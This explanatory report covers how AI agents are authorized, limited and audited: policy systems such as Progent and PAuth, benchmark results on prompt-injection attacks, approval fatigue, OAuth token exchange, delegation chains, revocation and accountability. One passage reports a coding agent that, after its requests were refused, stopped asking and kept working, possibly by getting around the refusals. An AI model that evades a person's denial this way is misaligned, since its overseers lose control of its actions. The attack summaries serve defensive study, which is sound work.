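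*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. Separate software compares each revision with the previous rules. A revision that only removes permissions takes effect automatically, but someone has to approve one that adds any. For the delivery-date agent, the first rules might allow a lookup but no email. After the lookup, a revision could add permission to email the customer's stored address, which would need approval. If the maker had instead allowed replies from the start, a revision that only restricted the recipient would not need approval.

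*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, which checks an agent's calls at the services that receive them. An OAuth scope can let an agent transfer money, but it doesn't specify that the user asked for one transfer of $100 to Bob. Under PAuth, each service receives the user's request and works out which calls should follow from it. Services also sign the data they return so that the agent can't alter it on the way.

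Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account. If the card company returns a signed balance of $400, the bank accepts a payment of $100 to that company, but asks the user before accepting $101, or $100 to anyone else. The same method could ensure that the delivery-date agent sends its reply only to the address that the order database had signed.

| Test | Attacks or calls outside the task | Ordinary tasks | Added work or cost |
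|---|---|---|---|
| Progent on the AgentDojo benchmark | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Completion stayed close to the level without a defense | 6% of rule changes would need approval |
| Progent on the ASB benchmark | Successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | Completion stayed close to the level without a defense | The model has to write and revise the rules |
| PAuth with fully specified tasks | Stopped all 634 calls | All 100 ran without asking the user | $0.002 to $0.038 per task, on average |
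| PAuth with the original wording | Stopped all 634 calls | 71 of 100 ran without asking the user | The user had to decide in the other 29 |

Progent's results are strong evidence partly because the researchers assumed a careless user who approved every request for more access. When a person reviewed the rules and removed unsuitable ones, no attacks succeeded. But Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older model, for the main tests. When they used Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent, and 0.5% with it.

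More recent models may resist the standard attacks on their own. *aiAuthZ (2026)* tested two models on AgentDojo's banking tasks in July 2026, using 20 combinations of task and attack for each, and no attack succeeded even without a defense. The test was small, and a model that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 20. A list of known payees also blocked seven calls the models attempted that would have served the attacker, so a fixed rule can still be useful when a model usually resists.

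PAuth's perfect score is for 634 calls that Sharma and colleagues created by changing amounts or recipients, using the wrong tools or skipping required conditions. These calls cover many things a compromised agent might do, but not attempts to mislead the model that interprets the user's request. When a call is blocked, the service asks the user for permission, so a user who always says yes would undo the protection.

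The 29 tasks that needed a decision show that requests in ordinary language can leave out details an agent needs. One original task was to add a new colleague to unnamed "necessary" Slack channels. People often make requests this way, and most would find it tiresome to specify every channel and time. PAuth ran without interruptions only after the researchers filled in such details, and they acknowledge that the benchmark's tasks suit their method.

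Both systems start from a request they can trust, which is a problem for an agent triggered by customers' emails. If the platform treated the email as the user's request, an attacker could write the rules. The platform would have to base the rules on the support worker's instructions and treat the email as untrusted data. Overnight, Progent could also deny all requests for more access. In its tests, this was the most secure of the fully automatic settings, but the agent couldn't handle an email that required access it didn't already have.

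When agents pass work to one another, their access needs a limit from the start. *Authority Is Not a String (2026)* describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that predicts what access a task needs before the agent reads any project files or tool results. This prediction sets the maximum access for the whole task, and any helper agents get access only within that limit. Text hidden in a project file can't raise the maximum, though it might still affect what the main agent requests for its helpers.

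A company can also make mistakes when writing narrow rules. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents (2026)* warns that errors in a policy can create new weaknesses or break legitimate work. For a simple agent that does the same job every night, a few fixed limits may be safer than a system that writes new ones for each email.

### Do people judge approval requests well?

Several of these methods leave the hardest decisions to a person. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how people make those decisions. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Some 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

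The participants reported their own behavior, and they may not like to admit that they approve things without reading them. They also volunteered and worked in software, so the results may not apply to a support worker who built an agent from a menu. That worker would probably find it harder to judge a request to run a command or change a database, but might find it easier to judge a request to send a particular reply to a customer, because they know what a good reply looks like.

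Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may be reasonable. They also describe better evidence from an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of its overreaching actions.

Yan also tested rules that people wrote in advance, which blocked less overreach than either having people approve each action or having another AI model review it. Many participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make decisions while they were busy. ChatGPT's action constraints may have a similar weakness, since a maker has to know which limits to describe.

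People may overlook the risk of granting read access. In the survey, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully, while 98.1% were more willing to grant permission to read. ChatGPT's default approvals make the same distinction. But if an agent can already send email, letting it read one more database may be what makes data theft possible.

Refusing a request may not limit the agent either. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

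People would probably judge approval requests better if the agent asked less often. If the delivery-date agent handles 60 emails a day and asks before every reply, someone has to make 60 decisions, nearly all of them routine. The company could let the agent send a delivery date to the address stored with the order and require approval for anything else. Each approval request should show facts from the order system, such as the stored address and the requested change. Parkinson and colleagues advise against relying on the agent's own explanation, because an attacker who controls the agent can also control what it tells the person deciding.

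## Recording on whose authority an agent acts

Even an agent with narrow access can change the wrong order or send a customer's details to the wrong person. Someone then has to find out who asked for the action, which agent carried it out and whose permission it used. When the delivery colleague looked up a refund history through the support worker's agent, the database logged only the support worker's name. Delegated authority is permission to act for a named person within limits that others can check and withdraw, and it requires a fuller record.

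### Impersonation and delegation

*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for exchanging access tokens, distinguishes two ways for a program to act for a person. In impersonation, the program receives some or all of the person's rights, and the target system can't tell the program from the person. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the target system can see both the program and the person it acts for.

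Either kind of token can be narrow. An impersonation token, for example, might last one minute and allow only reading. The difference between impersonation and delegation matters most when something goes wrong. If an agent mistakenly marks 400 orders as delivered in a minute, the log under impersonation shows 400 changes by the delivery colleague, and an investigator may suspect the colleague or someone who stole the colleague's password. Under delegation, the log also shows the agent, so an administrator can stop the agent without locking the colleague out.

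Delegation doesn't help much when an agent uses maker credentials. The stored sign-in belongs to the support worker, so a delegation token would identify the support worker and the agent but not the delivery colleague who made the request. To record the colleague, the platform has to start from the colleague's own sign-in.

### A token exchange, step by step

Suppose the delivery colleague asks the agent for a delivery date, and the agent has an identity of its own. The exchange could run like this:

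1. The colleague signs in to the low-code platform, which receives a token that identifies them. This is the subject token.
2. The agent obtains a token that identifies it. This is the actor token.
3. The platform sends both tokens to the authorization server and specifies the system it wants to reach and the scopes it wants. It also proves its own identity.
4. The authorization server checks both tokens, applies the company's rules, and either refuses or issues a new token.
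5. The agent presents the new token to the customer database, which checks it and returns the order.

The new token might contain these fields, with invented values:

```json
{
  "sub": "delivery-colleague",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "orders.read",
  "exp": 1796378700
}
```

The first `sub` identifies the subject, the person the agent acts for. The `act` field identifies the actor, which is the agent. The `aud` field identifies the system that should accept the token, and `scope` allows the agent to read orders. The expiry, `exp`, is in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 10:05 a.m. UTC on December 4, 2026. If the server issued the token at 10:00, the agent has five minutes to use it.

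RFC 8693 makes the actor token optional. Descope's *OAuth Token Exchange*, an explainer from a company that sells sign-in software, says that a request with only a subject token produces impersonation, because it gives the server no actor to record. Even when the platform sends both tokens, Jones and colleagues let the authorization server decide whether to put both identities in the new token. A company that buys a product with "RFC 8693 support" still has to check whether its logs will show both identities.

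The `act` field shows which agent the server issued the token for, but not who presented it, because an ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests using Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the sender to prove that it holds a secret key linked to the token. A thief who copies only the token then can't use it.

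Products may also put the two identities in different fields. AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* describes a custom token that has the agent in `sub` and the user in `onBehalfOf`. An investigator who expected the user in `sub`, as in the example above, would get the roles backward. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard from April, proposes one consistent format because the existing specifications don't provide one. The draft was due to expire on November 1, 2026.

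### Okta's salary test

A token can identify the right person and still grant too much access. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) criticizes the common shortcut of registering an agent as an ordinary service application and relying on token exchange to connect it to users. Okta sells identity products, including the alternative it recommends.

Okta set up a salary system with three scopes: reading one's own salary, reading every salary, and changing salaries. Three employees with different rights then used an assistant agent, which made three increasingly broad requests for each of them. Okta ran the test once with the agent registered as a service application and once with it registered under its own identity.

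| Employee | The employee's own rights | Most the agent obtained as a service application | Most it obtained with its own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Read own salary | Read and change every salary | Read own salary |
| Compensation planner | Read every salary | Read and change every salary | Read every salary |
| Finance chief | Read and change every salary | Read and change every salary | Read and change every salary |

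When the agent ran as a service application, it received a token for all nine requests, including three that exceeded the employee's rights. In the earlier notation, the server should have calculated U∩A∩S but calculated A∩S. The engineer's token still contained the engineer's email address, so a log based on it would have shown the engineer's name beside access the engineer never had.

Okta published the tokens but not the salary system's responses, so that system may have checked the engineer's rights itself and refused the request. The standard lets each company decide whether its authorization server applies the user's rights. Okta tested only its own servers, and it didn't try a service application with an added rule that checked the employee's group. The test shows that token exchange won't necessarily apply the user's limits, but not that every service application has this flaw. A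 company can check its own setup by having an employee with few rights ask an agent for something they aren't allowed to see.

### A delegation that the person signs

In the exchange above, the authorization server creates the token that lets the agent act. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the person sign the delegation too. Their design uses three tokens:

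- a user ID token, like the ones people already use to log in to websites;
- an agent ID token, which identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations;
- a delegation token, which the user signs and which refers to the other two.

The delegation token should include an expiry time or a way to check whether the user has revoked it. It can also contain the agent's goal and limits, and an address for logs. A service that receives a request can then check that a particular person authorized a particular agent, even if the service belongs to another company.

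Most people can't write formal access rules, so South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate users' instructions into such rules, much as ChatGPT does for action constraints. In one example, a user lets an agent read and write in the folders for "projectAlpha" but not in any financial folders. The model turns this instruction into a list of allowed and forbidden folders, the user corrects and approves the list, and ordinary software enforces it.

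South and colleagues leave the reliability of that translation to future work. They acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors, especially in long policies, and that an attacker might inject instructions into the translation. Their design could also require a separate sign-in for each service, and it would let the company that runs the login system track which services each agent uses.

If the support worker signed a delegation token for a low-code agent, the signature would prove that the worker agreed to lend the access, but not that the company allowed the worker to lend it to the delivery colleague.

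### Passing on less authority at each step

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that an agent should pass on only the part of its authority that the next agent needs, and never all of it. If D₀ is what the person may do, D₁ what the first agent may do and D₂ what the second may do, then D₂ ⊆ D₁ ⊆ D₀.

Suppose the delivery colleague, who can read and update every order and read drivers' schedules, wants to know why some of Friday's deliveries were late.

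1. The colleague authorizes a planning agent to read Friday's 80 orders and the drivers' schedules for 30 minutes. It can't update anything.
2. The planning agent finds six late orders and asks a second agent to summarize the customers' complaints about them. It passes on permission to read those six orders for five minutes, without the schedules.

If one complaint contains a prompt injection, the second agent can reach only six orders, even though the colleague could have changed every order.

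The planning agent could request the narrower token from an authorization server. Tomašev and colleagues suggest another method, "Delegation Capability Tokens", in which each agent adds restrictions to its token before passing it on. For example, a token might allow an agent only to read files in one Google Drive folder. They also suggest limiting which permissions an agent may pass on, since an agent that is good at its own task can still be bad at judging which other agents to trust.

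When the second agent belongs to another organization, the two agents may describe permissions differently. In an example from South and colleagues, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with the limits as it understands them, such as read-only access to two columns of the 2025 transactions, and the user or the first agent then approves and logs them. This can catch a misunderstanding, but the first organization still relies on the second to enforce the limits.

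An agent can give each helper less authority than it has and still delegate too much in total. Suppose a supervisor lets an agent issue up to $100 in refunds, and the agent gives two helpers permission to refund $60 each. Together, the helpers could refund $120. In their review, Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a central record of authority that covers both human delegates and agents. The system reserves an amount against the total before it issues a single-use credential. The first $60 refund would leave $40, so the system would refuse the second $60 refund.

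Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments, and they call their suggested changes to existing agent protocols illustrative. Much of their framework is for an open market where agents bid for work, earn reputations and put up money as a guarantee, none of which a company's internal agents do. The rule about shrinking authority doesn't depend on such a market, so a company could adopt it without the rest.

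### What products record

Snowflake's *Agent identity* describes how its cloud database marks sessions in which an AI agent is active. If the agent works for a user, the session still belongs to that user, but the query history also shows which type of agent ran each query. A second history shows which data each query opened and lists the agents involved, from the nearest to the one at the top of the chain. An agent that works alone can have a type of account that Snowflake reserves for agents.

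Companies can also use the mark to limit access. For example, they can hide a salary column whenever an agent is active, even if the user is allowed to see it. They can also set a ceiling, such as read-only access, that can only reduce what the user's roles allow. An application can attach a ceiling to the token for a single task, and an administrator can set one that the application can't loosen.

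However, Snowflake doesn't recognize every agent. An administrator has to label outside OAuth applications as agents. Snowflake also doesn't count a session as an agent's if it relies only on a programmatic access token, a credential that a program presents for a user. If a maker put such a token into a low-code agent, the history would list the agent's queries as the maker's, with no sign of the agent or of the colleague who asked.

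According to Google's *Manage flow attribution visibility (beta)*, actions by a Workspace Studio flow appear by default with the flow's name, its owner's name and a badge, which people inside and outside the company can see. Colleagues run their own copies of a flow, so the two names identify both the automation and the person whose access it used. But administrators can turn the label off, and some Workspace apps always show only the owner. An action that the owner reviews by hand may also appear under the owner's name alone.

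AWS recommends rules that stop agents from taking on roles meant for people. Instead of having users share a connection, its agent service stores access tokens for outside services separately for each combination of agent and user, so an agent working for the delivery colleague can't fetch the support worker's token. AWS also advises against giving several agents the same service account, because investigators then have trouble working out which agent acted.

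Microsoft now offers separate accounts for Copilot Studio agents, so a log can show the agent's name instead of the maker's. The log still needs a second name to show who made the request.

### Withdrawing authority when the maker leaves

If the support worker resigns, what the company should withdraw depends on whose authority the agent uses. An agent with maker credentials should lose its access, because its maker no longer has any right to the data. If the agent uses end-user credentials, each colleague's permission remains valid, but somebody else has to take responsibility for the agent. An agent with its own account would normally keep its access, so the company has to decide whether the agent still needs all of that access.

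Disabling the worker's account may not end the agent's access immediately. Under RFC 8693, exchanging one token for another creates no lasting link between them, so canceling the first doesn't necessarily cancel the second, although a company can build a system that cancels both. If the server issued a five-minute token at 10:00 and an administrator disabled the account at 10:02, the agent could still have access until 10:05.

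Three minutes is a small risk, but some exchanges last much longer. Jones and colleagues say that a server can issue a refresh token when a program must keep working with no user present after the original credential expires. Unattended agents fit that description, so they are the most likely to keep access that nobody remembers to cancel. For these agents, a company should test whether disabling the person's account also stops renewals.

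A system can also carry out approved work after the approver loses the authority to approve it. Suppose a supervisor approves a large refund at 4:55 p.m., the agent puts it in a queue, and the supervisor loses the right to approve refunds at 5:00. A program that processes the queue overnight might still pay the refund because it was approved. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes giving each state of an agent's authority a version number. If the refund was approved under version 41 and the current version is 42, the system rejects the refund just before it takes effect, and someone has to authorize it again. Shajari tested this only with a simulated trading system, so it is unknown how well it would work across a company's many connected services.

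Withdrawal also has to reach any agents further down the chain. Tomašev and colleagues recommend canceling active tokens along the whole chain when an agent behaves suspiciously, and companies could do the same when an agent's maker leaves. Okta says its product can revoke an agent's tokens everywhere at once if the agent has an identity in the company's directory, though its salary test didn't cover this. According to Okta, a service application would need custom software to do the same.

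### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has taken up many of these problems but hasn't yet produced a solution that companies can copy. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026), a draft concept paper, asked the public how to handle agents that act "on behalf of" someone, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to link that action to a person's authorization so that nobody can later deny it.

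The planned project would apply existing standards, including OAuth, to agents inside companies. One candidate is SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. When an employee leaves, a company could use SCIM to remove an agent's identity from every system instead of searching for each account.

Booth and colleagues' project leaves a gap for low-code tools because it excludes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents and uses them to write an answer. The project might therefore not cover the earlier example of an agent that answers 500 colleagues' questions from its maker's 40 document sites, even though that agent raises the same question of whose permissions apply.

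The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a November conference session (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's blog post, which draws on those responses, says that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all linked to the person or system that operates it. It also says that consumers will keep sharing credentials unless the secure option is the easy one. The same is probably true of makers at work.

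NIST aims to eventually publish a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NCCoE, the NIST center in charge, announces a summary of the comments and invites more. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". Galluzzo's session description in November still called the demonstration project "planned".

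### Who is accountable?

Suppose an administrator allows maker credentials, the support worker uses them in an agent and shares it, and the delivery colleague asks the agent a vague question. The agent then emails one customer's refund history to another. The mistake depended on all three people's choices, but none of them chose to send that email.

The customer would probably hold the company responsible. South and colleagues discuss a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The judge disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's own systems. That case was about a chatbot's answers, and courts may treat a leak by an agent that an employee built differently. South and colleagues also say it is uncertain how the law on acting for others will adapt to AI, but a company would be unwise to count on blaming the agent.

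Inside the company, responsibility is harder to divide. Tomašev and colleagues suggest following the contracts. If A hires B and B hires C, then A holds B responsible for C's mistakes, and B seeks compensation from C. The support worker and the delivery colleague have no such contract with each other. The "liability firebreak", which Tomašev and colleagues also propose, fits better. At a set point in the chain, an agent must either accept full liability for what follows or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. An agent has no money or job to lose, so in practice the company would have to make it stop and ask. For example, the agent could stop whenever a request would give a colleague data that the colleague can't open with their own access.

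Surapani and colleagues say people should be able to trace each of an agent's important actions to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterward. They found few documented systems that reliably meet all three requirements. In their model, a single party, the organization, chooses the tools, sets the policies and supplies the credentials. With low-code tools, the administrator sets the policies, while the maker chooses the tools and may supply the credentials, and each may not know what the other has done.

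Even a good delegation token leaves out part of this history. The one shown earlier identifies the colleague and the agent, but not the maker who chose the tools or the administrator who permitted the setup. To reconstruct the mistake, an investigator would also need the agent's settings at the time, the name of whoever last changed them, and the company policy in force then. The company could then hold the administrator responsible for what the platform allowed; the maker for the choice of account, tools and audience; and the colleague for the request.

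That division seems reasonable, but it could be unfair to the maker, who may have picked an option that the platform offered and the administrator left on. Tomašev and colleagues warn against a "moral crumple zone", where a person with little control takes the blame for a system's failure. A maker whose name is on every log entry could easily be blamed this way. So could an employee who approves an agent's requests all day, since NIST warns that habitual approval undermines the accountability it was meant to provide. Companies could reduce this risk by requiring whoever is responsible for the data to approve any agent that gives people access they don't already have. The record would then include someone who had the authority to grant that access.
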